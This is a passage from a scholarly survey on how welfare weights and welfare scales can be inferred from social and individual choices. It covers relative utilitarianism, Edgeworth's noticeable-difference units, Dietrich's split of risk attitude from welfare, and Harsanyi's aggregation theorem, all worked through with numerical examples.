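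An observer can also infer weights that nobody chose. A competitive market's allocation maximises some weighted sum of utilities, with larger weights for people who have more. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, analyse a case with logarithmic utilities in which everyone is equally sensitive to the money they save. The weight on a unit of each person's utility is then proportional to those savings, a principle they call "one dollar one vote". These weights describe the allocation correctly, but they are not evidence of whose welfare anyone thinks is more important.

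### Giving everyone the same range

An analyst must assume what counts as the same amount of utility for different people in order to separate weights from scales. Relative utilitarianism, which Dhillon and Mertens named in 1999, assumes that the difference in utility between the worst and best options is the same for everyone. It sets each person's vNM utility to 0 at their worst option and 1 at their best, then adds the utilities with equal weights.

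Börgers and Choo derive the rule from the Pareto principle and three conditions on the planner's revealed ratios. First, the ratio between any two people can depend only on those two people's preferences, which rules out giving someone extra weight because her tastes are unusual. Second, the ratio must not change when people revise their view of a redundant option, meaning one that everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the other options. This second condition prevents the planner from giving less weight to people whose tastes she disapproves of. Third, the planner must treat everyone symmetrically. In a society of at least three people with many more options than people, these conditions force every ratio to equal 1.

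Börgers and Choo present the conditions as a possible description of planners. They do not assess whether real planners meet them, but an observer could check. For example, the planner with k = 4 is not a relative utilitarian, because her ratio is 1.2.

Critics doubt that "best" and "worst" mean the same thing for different people. In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) cite an example from Luce and Raiffa in which a rich person and a poor person face gambles over a single dollar, and the normalisation gives the dollar the same value for both. Defenders such as Isbell and Segal reply that the rule was never meant to imply equal welfare, and that treating everyone's best option as equivalent is a matter of fairness. This position is coherent, but it means that the scale no longer measures welfare. An observer who adopts the scale for this reason has put a moral judgement into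 the welfare numbers, and the equal weights she then finds partly reflect that judgement.

Kenneth Arrow objected that adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose Ann and Ben get a fourth option, w, with a utility of 5 for Ann and −6 for Ben. Both like w less than they like x or y. But Ben's utility now ranges from −6 to 3, so his rescaled utility rises from 0 to 0.67 for x and from 0.67 to 0.89 for y. The totals become 1.67 for x and 1.49 for y, so adding w switches the rule's choice from y to x.

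Börgers and Choo accept that relative utilitarianism violates Arrow's independence condition. Their own condition on redundant options is much weaker, and they point out that replacing it with Arrow's would bring back versions of his impossibility theorem. An analyst with only preferences to work from has to give up some condition, but this doesn't make the switch from y to x any easier to defend. The violation also means that an observer must know which options the planner considered before she can calculate any weights.

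Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest a different normalisation for distributing income or consumption, where there may be no best outcome. They give everyone's vNM utility the same level and slope at the poverty line. If people are averse to risk, their utility curves are steeper below the line and flatter above it, so an extra dollar is worth more to someone below the line than to someone above it. The scale no longer depends on extreme options, but somebody has to choose the poverty line.

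### Counting noticeable differences

Francis Edgeworth proposed another common unit in 1881: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Argenziano and Gilboa revive the idea with a model in which a person prefers one option to another only if its utility is higher by more than a threshold δ, the just-noticeable difference. For example, most people can tell coffee with no sugar from coffee with a spoonful, but hardly anyone can tell no sugar from a single grain, or one grain from two.

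This threshold supplies the missing unit. If an analyst doubles Ben's utility, she must also double his δ to describe the same choices, so the number of noticeable steps between two options stays the same. Suppose that in the original example Ann notices changes in utility of more than 2 and Ben notices changes of more than 0.25. In noticeable steps, x is worth (5, 0), y (3, 8) and z (0, 12). The totals are 5, 11 and 12, so the rule picks z, while relative utilitarianism picked y. On this scale, the planner with k = 4 gives Ben half of Ann's weight.

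Argenziano and Gilboa also derive equal weights per step from a condition they call Consistency. Under this condition, if two allocations differ only in what Ben receives, society prefers one to the other exactly when Ben does. Society has its own threshold, which they set at 1. A change worth exactly δ to Ben is too small for him to notice, so it can raise society's utility by at most 1. He notices any larger change, so it must raise society's utility by more than 1. If society's utility is continuous, a step of exactly δ must therefore raise it by exactly 1. The same is true for Ann, and adding up the steps gives a sum in which each person's utility has a weight of 1/δ.

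Consistency never mentions two people at once, but it implies a comparison between them because society's threshold is the same whoever is affected. Someone who thinks that Ann's smallest noticeable improvement matters more than Ben's will reject the condition, and no measurement of thresholds would show her to be wrong. Argenziano and Gilboa grant that being able to measure thresholds does not by itself make them the right basis for comparing people. It shows only that economists cannot dismiss weighted utilitarianism as meaningless. But they also find it ethically appealing to give each noticeable step equal weight, and they defend this with examples as well as with Consistency. If a department has one reserved parking space, most people would give it to a colleague who uses a wheelchair rather than to one who can walk. Having to park elsewhere and climb two stairs would be a noticeable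 burden to the first colleague but not to the second.

Argenziano and Gilboa also discuss an objection about education. A wine connoisseur notices many steps between an exquisite bottle and an ordinary one, while a novice notices few, so the rule gives the better bottle to the connoisseur. That seems unfair if she learned to notice the steps by drinking good wine that the novice never had the chance to try. They reply that their model covers a single period. Over a longer time, giving the novice the better bottle might teach him to notice more, which would count in his favour. They leave that model to future work.

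### Deriving income comparisons from different tastes

*Income Anonymity* (Eden and Freitas, 2023) ranks income distributions without utility scales. It uses only people's ordinal preferences over combinations of income and prices, along with two axioms. The first is the Pareto principle. The second, also called Income Anonymity, is that when everyone faces the same prices, it doesn't matter who has which income. If people have the same tastes, the axioms allow any degree of aversion to inequality, but if their tastes differ, at most one ranking of income distributions satisfies both axioms.

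Suppose Ann always spends half her income on travel and Ben never travels. Both have an income of 20,000. The price of travel then quadruples, so Ann needs 40,000 to be as well off as before, while Ben still needs 20,000.

1. By the Pareto principle, society is indifferent between (20,000, 20,000) at the old prices and (40,000, 20,000) at the new ones.
2. By Income Anonymity, it is also indifferent between (40,000, 20,000) and (20,000, 40,000) at the new prices.
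3. Ann's 20,000 at the new prices is as good for her as 10,000 at the old ones, and Ben's 40,000 is worth the same to him at either. By the Pareto principle again, society is indifferent between the last distribution and (10,000, 40,000) at the old prices.

Society must therefore be indifferent between incomes of (20,000, 20,000) and (10,000, 40,000) at the old prices. This amounts to ranking by the sum of the logarithms of income, and deriving it requires no assumption about how much welfare income brings.

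In general, the social value of an extra dollar at income m is proportional to 1/(c₁(m) − c₂(m)), where c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of some good that two people with different tastes would buy at that income. If each person buys goods in fixed proportions as income rises, the gap c₁ − c₂ is proportional to income, and social welfare is the sum of the logarithms of people's incomes. If the gap stays constant, an extra dollar has the same value at every income, and society should maximise total income.

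Models A and B in the previous section both rank (20,000, 20,000) and (10,000, 40,000) as equally good. The criterion determines the composite function f, here the logarithm, but does not separate the part due to diminishing marginal utility from the part due to priority for the worse off. Eden and Freitas show that the ranking has the form of a utilitarian sum, but they do not claim that the utilities in that sum measure anything real.

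They acknowledge that Income Anonymity is a poor principle when people have very different needs, as in Sen's example of a disabled person who gets less from any given income. They offer two defences for ordinary cases. First, without good evidence about who gets more from an income, an analyst may have no reason to treat two people with the same budget differently. Second, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that fairness concerns the resources devoted to each person's life, not the utility people derive from them.

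The two axioms also often conflict. If Ann would buy more of some good than Ben at low incomes but less at high incomes, no ranking satisfies both axioms, and one such pair in the population is enough to cause the conflict. Eden and Freitas accept that in a large population the axioms are consistent only in "knife-edge cases". They reply that if the social ranking changes smoothly with people's preferences, the result is still a guide for societies close to a consistent case.

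Eden and Freitas tested whether the axioms are close to consistent in the United States, using spending data from 5,549 single consumers in 2021 and 2022. They estimated the social value of income 20 times, once for each combination of five kinds of spending and four pairs of heavy and light spenders. If the axioms were consistent, all 20 curves would be identical. The curves differed but were similar, with η between about 0.6 and 1.2, and a logarithm (η = 1) fitted most of them well. But Eden and Freitas assumed that a person who spends more on a good than others with the same income would do so at every income. This rules out reversals like Ann and Ben's, so the similarity of the curves is no evidence that such reversals are rare.

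## Whether choices under risk measure welfare

To divide the composite function into v and g, an observer needs evidence about v that does not come from choices about distributing income between people. Economists often look for it in the risks each person takes with her own income. If Ann's gambles show how much better off she is with 40,000 than with 20,000, the observer can allow for diminishing marginal utility in a society's choices and see whether any priority for the worse off remains.

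### How lotteries yield a utility function

Suppose Ann is indifferent between an income of 20,000 for sure and a coin toss that gives her 10,000 or 40,000. An observer can set her utility at 0 for 10,000 and 1 for 40,000. The coin toss then has an expected utility of ½, so 20,000 also has a utility of ½. The observer can find the utility of other incomes in between by changing the odds. If Ann is indifferent between 30,000 for sure and a 79 percent chance of 40,000, with 10,000 otherwise, the utility of 30,000 is 0.79.

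These numbers are Ann's vNM utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person ranks lotteries by the expected value of such a function if her preferences meet four conditions:

- She can compare any two lotteries.
- If she prefers L to M and M to N, she prefers L to N.
- In that case, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Her preference between two lotteries stays the same if each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third.

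Ann's choices determine her utility function except for its zero and unit, so they fix the ratio between any two differences in utility. On her scale, the rise from 10,000 to 20,000 is the same size as the rise from 20,000 to 40,000. That agrees with Model A, where welfare is ln x. In Model B, where welfare is √x, the coin toss gives 100 or 200 units of welfare, and the midpoint of 150 corresponds to an income of 22,500 rather than 20,000. So if Ann ranks prospects by their expected welfare, Model A has the right welfare function for her and Model B does not. An observer who found that everyone gambled like Ann could then conclude that the society in the two models was utilitarian.

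### Bernoulli's hypothesis and its critics

In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people should maximise expected welfare instead of expected money. John Broome used the name "Bernoulli's hypothesis" for the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility therefore measures welfare. Harsanyi accepted the claim, and Broome defended it more systematically. On Harsanyi's view, someone turns down a fair bet only because losing would reduce her welfare by more than winning would increase it.

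Sen and the economist John Weymark raised this objection, which the philosopher Greaves sets out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Suppose Ann's welfare is √x after all. She accepts 20,000, which gives her 141.4 units of welfare, instead of a coin toss that would give her 150 on average, because she dislikes risk to her welfare. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions allow this. An observer can represent her ranking of lotteries by expected utility, or equally well by the welfare she gets from the sure income she finds as good as each lottery. Only the first representation has the form of an expected value, and the theorem does not show that a measure of welfare must have that form.

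Harsanyi never answered this directly. Sen wrote that vNM utilities matter for predicting choices under uncertainty, but that nobody has to use them to talk about welfare. Harsanyi called the separate terminology an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves suggests that the two men may have disagreed about what gives a concept its meaning. Perhaps Harsanyi wanted a procedure for measuring welfare, which gambles supplied, while Sen was content to rely on introspection. Greaves rejects both standards, because demanding a separate measurement procedure would rule out "mass" and "force" in Newtonian physics, and relying on introspection alone would allow meaningless words.

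She defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no exact meaning that he could have got wrong. Everyone can tell which of two cubic packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. Similarly, people before the 1940s may have known which lives were better without a definite idea of how much better. If so, Harsanyi was free to adopt the vNM scale as a more precise meaning for an old word, and his only fault was not saying so.

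This defence turns Bernoulli's hypothesis into a definition. An observer who accepts it can still ask whether a society adds up people's vNM utilities, and could find that it does not. But the definition does not answer a prioritarian like Parfit, who thinks that benefits have a definite size regardless of how people gamble on them. Greaves also requires that a new meaning sharpen existing usage without contradicting it. If most people made firm and consistent judgements about the size of welfare gains, and those judgements conflicted with their choices between gambles, the vNM scale would fail this requirement.

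The preferences that people's choices reveal can also differ from their welfare, because people sometimes choose for the sake of others or give in to temptation. In those cases, even a utility function that correctly measured the strength of someone's preferences would not measure her welfare.

### Four explanations of the same gambles

In *Welfare vs. Utility*, Dietrich (2026) argues that a person's vNM utility depends on both her welfare function and her attitude to risk in welfare, which he calls her intrinsic risk attitude. The same concave utility function can then have four kinds of explanation. The table applies them to Ann, whose vNM utility is ln x. The third column gives the sure income that would provide the expected welfare of her coin toss between 10,000 and 40,000.

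| Welfare function | Welfare from an extra dollar as income rises | Sure income with the same expected welfare | Ann's attitude to risk in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Constant | 25,000 | Averse |
| ln x | Falling | 20,000 | Neutral |
| √x | Falling more slowly | 22,500 | Slightly averse |
| x² | Rising | 29,200 | Strongly averse |

Ann accepts 20,000 in every row, but only the second row fits Bernoulli's hypothesis that people are risk-neutral in welfare. Bernoulli had corrected the mistake of assuming that people are risk-neutral in money, but Dietrich thinks he repeated it by assuming that they are risk-neutral in welfare.

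### A constant attitude to risk in welfare

Dietrich replaces neutrality with a weaker assumption, that a person's attitude to risk in welfare is constant. If every possible outcome of a prospect improves by the same amount of welfare, the sure level of welfare that she finds equally good must rise by that amount. For example, if an even chance of 1 or 2 units is as good to her as 1.4 units for sure, an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as 2.4. A neutral person also meets the condition, with sure levels of 1.5 and 2.5.

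The same condition would be implausible for money. Someone who values an even chance of $0 or $10,000 at $2,000 would have to value an even chance of $100,000 or $110,000 at $102,000. Most people would value the second gamble at more than that, since $10,000 makes little difference to the welfare of someone who already has $100,000. Stating the condition in terms of welfare removes this objection.

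To see what the condition implies, treat utility U as a function of welfare v. A constant attitude means that the second derivative of U divided by the first is a fixed number, r. The solution that has a value of 0 and a slope of 1 at zero welfare is

U = (e^(rv) − 1)/r,

and solving for v gives

v = ln(rU + 1)/r.

Dietrich writes W for v and ρ for r. When r is 0, the formula reduces to v = U, which is Bernoulli's hypothesis. The person is averse to risk in welfare if r is negative and seeks it if r is positive. In the example with 1.4 units, r is about −0.82. Adding a constant to welfare leaves the ranking unchanged, as with Mirrlees's exponential function.

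Dietrich also derives the condition from two assumptions about how people choose. The first is that a person's ranking of prospects does not depend on her current situation, and the second is that she evaluates prospects only by the welfare they might add or take away. He thinks the second fits the idea that caution is a character trait that people keep whether they are doing well or badly. But a person could be more careful with her welfare when she has little of it, without any change in character. Few people would call it inconsistent to refuse a gamble when miserable and accept the same gamble when thriving.

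### Splitting the curvature of utility

The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt measured risk aversion by the curvature of vNM utility, U″/U′, where the derivatives are with respect to income. Economists usually add a minus sign so that cautious people get a positive number, but Dietrich leaves it out. If U is some function φ of welfare, then U′ = φ′v′ and U″ = φ″(v′)² + φ′v″. Dividing the second by the first gives

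U″/U′ = v″/v′ + v′ × (φ″/φ′).

The first term on the right is the rate at which the welfare from an extra dollar changes. The second is the intrinsic risk attitude, φ″/φ′, multiplied by the welfare from an extra dollar, because a gamble over money puts little welfare at risk if money makes little difference to welfare. The formula holds whether or not the intrinsic risk attitude is constant.

For Ann, U″/U′ is −1/x. If her welfare is √x, diminishing marginal utility accounts for half of this, −1/(2x), and aversion to risk in welfare accounts for the other half. Her intrinsic risk attitude is then −1/√x, which is −0.01 at an income of 10,000 and −0.005 at 40,000. Because it is not constant, Dietrich's condition rules out this explanation.

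It also excludes the rows of Ann's table with x and x². If her utility is ln x at every positive income, it has no upper or lower limit, so rU + 1 is positive at every income only if r is 0. The constant attitude alone then implies Bernoulli's hypothesis. For people whose utility has an upper or lower limit, it allows more than one value of r.

### The two remaining assumptions

Ben is more cautious than Ann and would take 16,000 in place of the coin toss. Let x be income as a multiple of a poverty line of 10,000, and suppose his utility is 1 − 1/x, which has no lower limit but always stays below 1, however rich he becomes. Any r from −1 to 0 is compatible with his choices and with a constant attitude. The table shows his welfare for three of these values, with welfare set to 0 at the poverty line in each case.

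| r | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Ceiling on welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bernoulli) | −1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.58 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| −1 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 | None |

To choose between the rows, Dietrich assumes that every level of welfare, however high or low, occurs in some possible situation, even if that situation is purely theoretical. Only the last row satisfies this assumption. In general, if utility has a ceiling, r must be −1 divided by the ceiling. If it has a floor, r must be −1 divided by the floor, and the floor is negative when utility is zero at the poverty line. If it has neither, r is 0.

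The last assumption, normalisation, sets welfare to 0 and the rate at which welfare rises with income to 1 at a reference point such as the poverty line. Without it, the assumptions of a constant attitude and a full range still determine a person's welfare up to the choice of zero and unit. Dietrich proves that adding normalisation leaves exactly one welfare function that fits the person's choices. The theorem requires the person's utility function to be smooth, to have a slope that is never zero, and to be unbounded in at least one direction.

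For one person, normalisation only sets the scale. An observer who applies it to both Ann and Ben is claiming that they are equally well off at the poverty line and gain equally from an extra dollar there. Fleurbaey and Zuber used the same method for vNM utility. Dietrich suggests that people in misery may be alike in welfare because tastes, such as a preference for Bach over Beethoven, start to matter only after basic needs are met. He concedes that wealth may be too incomplete a description of someone's situation for this to be true.

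### Why the degree of risk aversion drops out

Economists often assume that people have constant relative risk aversion, which means that U″/U′ is −α/x for some constant α. Ann's α is 1 and Ben's is 2. A person with this pattern who would pay a certain share of her income to avoid a gamble over percentages of it would pay the same share if she were richer. With x again measured in multiples of the reference income, normalised utility is

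U = (x^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α),

or ln x when α is 1. The welfare function follows in three steps.

1. If α is above 1, utility has a ceiling of 1/(α − 1). If α is below 1, it has a floor of −1/(1 − α). The full-range rule gives r = 1 − α in both cases.
2. Then rU + 1 = x^(1−α).
3. Therefore v = ln(x^(1−α))/(1 − α) = ln x.

The parameter α cancels, so everyone with constant relative risk aversion, from the nearly reckless to the extremely cautious, has logarithmic welfare. Dietrich regards this as an advantage, because economists disagree about the value of α and welfare no longer depends on it. But it also means that an observer who learns how cautious someone is learns nothing about how quickly her welfare rises with income.

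Oddly, the result implies that someone with α below 1 can be averse to risk in money but count as risk-loving in welfare. A person whose α is 0.5 would accept no less than 22,500 in place of Ann's coin toss. That is less than the average prize of 25,000, so this person is averse to risk in money. But it is more than 20,000, the income at which their logarithmic welfare is midway between its two possible levels, so they count as risk-loving in welfare.

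An earlier paper, Sinn's *Psychophysical Laws in Risk Theory* (1985), derived constant relative risk aversion from Weber's law, under which the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is a fixed percentage of that stimulus. If the law applied to income, and welfare were the number of noticeable steps, as Edgeworth proposed, welfare would be logarithmic in income whatever people's attitudes to risk. This would support Dietrich's conclusion without his assumption about range, but someone would have to show that income behaves like a stimulus and that each noticeable step adds the same amount of welfare.

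The same data can imply that a society is prioritarian or that it favours the better off, depending on the assumptions used to measure welfare. The earlier society with η = 1.5 values a dollar eight times as much for one person as for someone with four times the income. Suppose everyone in it has Ben's α of 2. Under Bernoulli's hypothesis, the dollar adds 16 times as much welfare to the poorer person, so the society gives each unit of her welfare half the weight it gives the richer person's, which favours the better off. Under Dietrich's assumptions, the dollar adds four times as much welfare to her, so her welfare gets double weight and the society is prioritarian.

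### How much depends on the full-range assumption

For Ben, the result depends almost entirely on the full-range assumption. Every row of his table is consistent with his choices and the constant attitude, but a rise in income from 100,000 to 1,000,000 adds 0.09 units of welfare in the first row and 2.30 in the last.

The assumption also makes his welfare at ordinary incomes depend on choices that nobody will ever observe. Suppose Ben's α is 2 up to an income of 1,000,000 and 1 above it, with a smooth join. His choices among incomes below the join stay the same, but his utility now rises without limit, so r is 0 and his welfare below the join becomes 1 − 1/x instead of ln x. An observer with unlimited data on incomes up to 1,000,000 could not tell which is right. Dietrich points out that the Arrow–Pratt measure is local, whereas r depends on the whole range of utility. In practice he recommends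 fitting a standard family of utility functions to the data, so the analyst's choice of family determines the ends of the curve that the data don't cover.

Dietrich argues for a full range by starting from any situation and moving to a better one, then to a third that is better by the same amount, and so on. If the sequence never ends, welfare has no upper limit, and if a similar sequence of worse situations never ends, it has no lower limit. But if money eventually stops improving a life, a sequence of incomes ends. Other goods might extend it, since good health or close friendships could raise a rich person's welfare further. The observer would then need Ben's utility over those goods too, and its upper limit might differ from the limit for income alone. In that case, the derivation of ln x no longer works.

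The welfare measure also depends on the assumption of a constant attitude to risk. Dietrich proves a more general theorem in which the analyst may assume a constant attitude to risk in some transformation of welfare. If that transformation is the logarithm, people have a constant attitude to risk in ratios of welfare, and welfare takes only positive values. For constant relative risk aversion, his formula then gives welfare as a power of income, x^q. The level and slope that the analyst assigns to welfare at the reference point determine q, and α again cancels out.

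With q = ½, this is Model B's welfare function. An observer could therefore reach Model A by assuming a constant attitude to welfare differences, or Model B by assuming a constant attitude to welfare ratios and a suitable scale. Dietrich prefers the original version because he thinks a stable character responds equally to gains of the same size. He calls this a conjecture and supports it with an informal argument. Testing it would require a measure of welfare that did not already depend on the conjecture.

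### Judgements about differences in welfare

One way to get such a measure is to ask people to compare the sizes of different gains. A person might judge that moving from 10,000 to 20,000 would improve her life as much as moving from 20,000 to 40,000. Measurement theorists call a full ranking of such changes a difference order. If the judgements are consistent and cover enough situations, they determine a welfare scale except for its zero and unit. Consistency requires, for example, that if moving from A to B is at least as large an improvement as moving from D to E, and B to C is at least as large as E to F, then A to C is at least as large as D to F.

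The observer could ask Ann which income is halfway, in welfare, between 10,000 and 40,000. Ann would answer 20,000 if her welfare is logarithmic in income, and 22,500 if it is the square root of income. The observer could then compare this answer with Ann's choice about the coin toss.

Ben's answer would be more informative, because Bernoulli's hypothesis and Dietrich's assumptions imply different halfway incomes for him. Bernoulli's hypothesis implies 16,000, the income he would accept in place of the coin toss, while Dietrich's assumptions imply 20,000, as they do for everyone with constant relative risk aversion. A survey could therefore ask many people both questions. The results would favour Bernoulli's hypothesis if halfway incomes fell as people's caution about money rose, and Dietrich's assumptions if they stayed near 20,000.

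This test will not satisfy economists who accept only choices as evidence. Choices show that a rise from 10,000 to 40,000 is larger than a rise from 10,000 to 20,000, because the first includes the second. But Dietrich notes that they reveal only a fragment of the difference order. The rest has to come from people's reports about themselves or from someone else's judgements about their lives.

The reports may also be biased. Greene and Baron found that people treated ratings of utility as if utility itself had diminishing value. If subjects did this when comparing gains in welfare, v would look too concave, and the observer would underestimate the priority the society gives to the worse off. Other subjects might average the two incomes and answer 25,000. Repeating the questions at different incomes would reveal random or inconsistent answers, but not a bias that affected all the answers in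 the same way.

### Risk attitude as the weighting of probabilities

The decision theorist Peter Wakker and the philosopher Lara Buchak place a person's risk attitude somewhere else. In their rank-dependent models, a cautious person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a prospect, much as a generalised Gini rule gives extra weight to the worse-off members of a society. For a prospect with two outcomes, where the better one has probability p, the value is

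u(worse) + w(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

The function w converts probabilities into weights. Expected utility is the special case in which w(p) equals p. Someone whose w(½) is below ½ is pessimistic about coin tosses. Dietrich observes that this view makes his question trivial, because all of a person's attitude to risk is in w, so u can measure her welfare.

Either a concave u or pessimism could explain Ann's first answer, as the second column below shows. A second question separates these explanations because w(½) must be the same number for every coin toss.

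| Welfare function u | w(½) if Ann takes 20,000 for a toss between 10,000 and 40,000 | What she would take for a toss between 10,000 and 90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ln x | 0.50 | 30,000 |
| √x | 0.41 | 33,400 |
| x | 0.33 | 36,700 |

To distinguish between the three rows, the second question needs prizes in a different ratio from those in the first. If the observer had asked about a toss between 40,000 and 160,000, which has the same ratio, the prediction would have been 80,000 in all three rows.

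Rank-dependent models can also accommodate some choices that expected utility cannot, such as those in the Allais paradox, where many people change their preference between two lotteries when the experimenter removes an outcome that both share. No vNM utility function represents these people's preferences, and an analyst who fits one anyway may mistake pessimism for diminishing marginal utility. For example, if Ann's second answer were 33,400, an analyst who assumed expected utility after the first question would have chosen ln x when √x fits both answers.

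But a better description of her choices does not show that u measures her welfare. The Sen–Weymark objection applies to u here as it did to vNM utility, because Ann's dislike of risk in welfare could affect the shape of u as well as the weights. If her second answer were 30,000, w(½) would be ½, and if she treated other probabilities in the same way, the model would reduce to expected utility. Wakker and Buchak would then have to say, as Bernoulli's hypothesis does, that she is neutral to risk in welfare and that ln x measures how well off she is.

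## What social choices under risk can reveal

An observer who cannot work out people's welfare from their own gambles can instead compare a society's choices between risky policies with what the people affected would have chosen. In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem about societies that respect people's preferences between such policies, and he took it as an argument for utilitarianism.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

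The theorem is about lotteries over outcomes for a whole group. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state it with three premises:

- Individual expected utility: each person's preferences between the lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so a vNM utility function represents them.
- Social expected utility: society's preferences between the lotteries meet the same conditions.
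- Ex ante Pareto: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If someone prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, society prefers it too.

"Ex ante" refers to people's preferences before they learn how the lottery turns out. From these premises it follows that society ranks lotteries by the expected value of

a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ,

where Uᵢ is a vNM utility function for person i and aᵢ is a positive weight.

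To see why, suppose Ann and Ben can each have a utility of 0 or 1. Ex ante Pareto implies that society's utility for a lottery depends only on each person's expected utility. Let S(a, b) be society's utility when Ann's expected utility is a and Ben's is b, and set S(0, 0) = 0.

1. A coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 0) gives Ann an expected utility of ½ and Ben 0. Society also ranks lotteries by expected utility, so S(½, 0) is half of S(1, 0). The same reasoning works for other odds, so Ann's contribution is proportional to her utility. So is Ben's.
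2. A coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each of them ½. A coin toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0) does too. Ann and Ben are both indifferent between the two tosses, so society must be indifferent as well.
3. Therefore ½S(1, 0) + ½S(0, 1) = ½S(1, 1), and S(1, 1) is the sum of S(1, 0) and S(0, 1).

With other probabilities, the same steps give the weighted sum S(a, b) = a × S(1, 0) + b × S(0, 1). Step 2 rules out a concern for equality. A toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) always leaves one person ahead, while a toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0) always leaves them equal. Society must be indifferent to this difference because Ann and Ben both are.

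### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not give people equal weights. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that it could do so only if the scale of each person's utility had a meaning of its own. Harsanyi accepted in 1955 that different observers could use different weights. He later proposed choosing everyone's utility function so that the weights came out equal. Mongin and Pivato object that none of his premises justifies this, and they think his 1955 position was correct.

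*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* describes a version of the theorem that closes this gap. It starts from a single ranking of everyone's prospects, which already includes judgements such as whether Ann's prospects under one policy are better than Ben's under another. These comparisons fully determine society's ranking. An observer who has data only on Ann's and Ben's own gambles would need another source for the comparisons.

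The theorem also does not show that the numbers in the sum measure welfare. Suppose each person's vNM utility is some increasing function φ of her welfare. Society then ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of φ(welfare). This sum is utilitarian if φ is a straight line for everyone, as Bernoulli's hypothesis implies, and the weights are equal on a common welfare scale. If φ is instead the same concave function for everyone, the sum has the form of a prioritarian one, but φ, which reflects people's own caution, takes the place of the priority function g.

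A weighted sum is separable whatever the utility numbers measure, so an observer who knows that a society satisfies the three premises can reject a generalised Gini rule but not prioritarianism. Mongin and Pivato also think that some of Harsanyi's critics claim too much. Sen and Weymark's objection shows that vNM utility might not measure welfare, but the claim that it does not measure welfare needs separate evidence.

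### When a society overrules everyone

Suppose Ann and Ben can have either a coin toss or a certain welfare of 45 each. Heads gives each of them a welfare of 100, and tails gives each of them 0. If they both maximise expected welfare, they prefer the toss, which gives each of them 50 on average. A society that adds up their vNM utilities also prefers the toss. But a prioritarian society that maximises the expected sum of √welfare chooses the sure option, which scores 2 × √45, or about 13.4, while the toss scores 10. It does so even though both people prefer the toss.

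The observer can notice this without the welfare numbers, just by knowing that Ann and Ben both prefer the toss but society picks the other option. No positively weighted sum of their vNM utilities can produce that choice.

It is harder to say what the choice reveals about welfare. Suppose Ann's and Ben's choices between gambles imply that the sure option has a vNM utility of 0.45 for each of them, on a scale where tails is 0 and heads is 1. The welfare they get from the sure option then depends on their attitude to risk in welfare. The table fixes welfare at 0 for tails and 100 for heads, and gives each score per person.

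| Attitude to risk in welfare | vNM utility proportional to | Welfare from the sure option | Society maximises the expected sum of | Score of the toss | Score of the sure option | Society chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | welfare | 45 | welfare | 50 | 45 | Toss |
| Averse | √welfare | 20.25 | √welfare | 5 | 4.5 | Toss |
| Neutral | welfare | 45 | √welfare | 5 | 6.7 | Sure option |
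| Seeking | welfare² | 67.1 | welfare | 50 | 67.1 | Sure option |

Ann and Ben choose the toss in every row. When society also chooses the toss, it may be utilitarian, or it may be prioritarian with a g that matches their aversion to risk. When society chooses the sure option, it may be prioritarian, or it may be utilitarian with members who like risk. In that last case, the sure option gives more welfare on average, and society disregards its members' liking for the gamble.

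The comparison therefore shows whether society is more cautious than its members, and the observer could measure by how much by lowering the sure option until society was indifferent. In the row with neutral people and a prioritarian society, Ann and Ben would require a sure welfare of 50, while society would accept 25. But she sees these levels only as incomes or states of health, and the gap shows how sharply society's function curves relative to people's vNM utility. Dividing that curvature between welfare and priority requires an assumption about people's attitudes to risk in welfare, much as dividing the composite function required an assumption about v.

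Society may also be cautious for reasons unrelated to priority. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) argues that someone who acts for society will be more careful than in her private affairs, and criticises Harsanyi's approach for requiring social and individual attitudes to risk to be identical. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, considers the fear that a disaster for one whole generation could threaten the existence of the next. He replies that this fear is out of place if the analysis already includes future generations, but an observer could not be sure that a real government's analysis included them.

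The odds must also be common knowledge. Suppose a project will bring 100 to either Ann or Ben and 0 to the other, and the alternative is 60 each. If each is 80 percent sure of winning, both expect 80 and favour the project. But the project yields a total of 100 whoever wins, against 120 for the alternative, so a utilitarian would overrule them. Mongin and Pivato report a general result of this kind. If two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, but rank at least one pair of options alike, a society that maximises expected utility with its own probabilities cannot respect all their shared preferences.

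People can also be wrong about their own interests. Greaves states Harsanyi's premises in terms of what is better for each person. This is the same as what each person prefers only if people's good consists in satisfying their preferences. For these reasons, Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, defends ex ante Pareto only where everyone has the same evidence, knows what is good for them and chooses rationally. A laboratory coin toss might come close to these conditions, but most public policies do not.

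### Ex post and ex ante prioritarianism

The society that overruled Ann and Ben was ex post prioritarian. It sums g(welfare) across people in each possible outcome, then takes the expected value of those sums. This satisfies social expected utility but violates ex ante Pareto. An ex ante prioritarian society instead applies g to each person's expected welfare and sums the results. If people maximise expected welfare, this satisfies ex ante Pareto but violates social expected utility.

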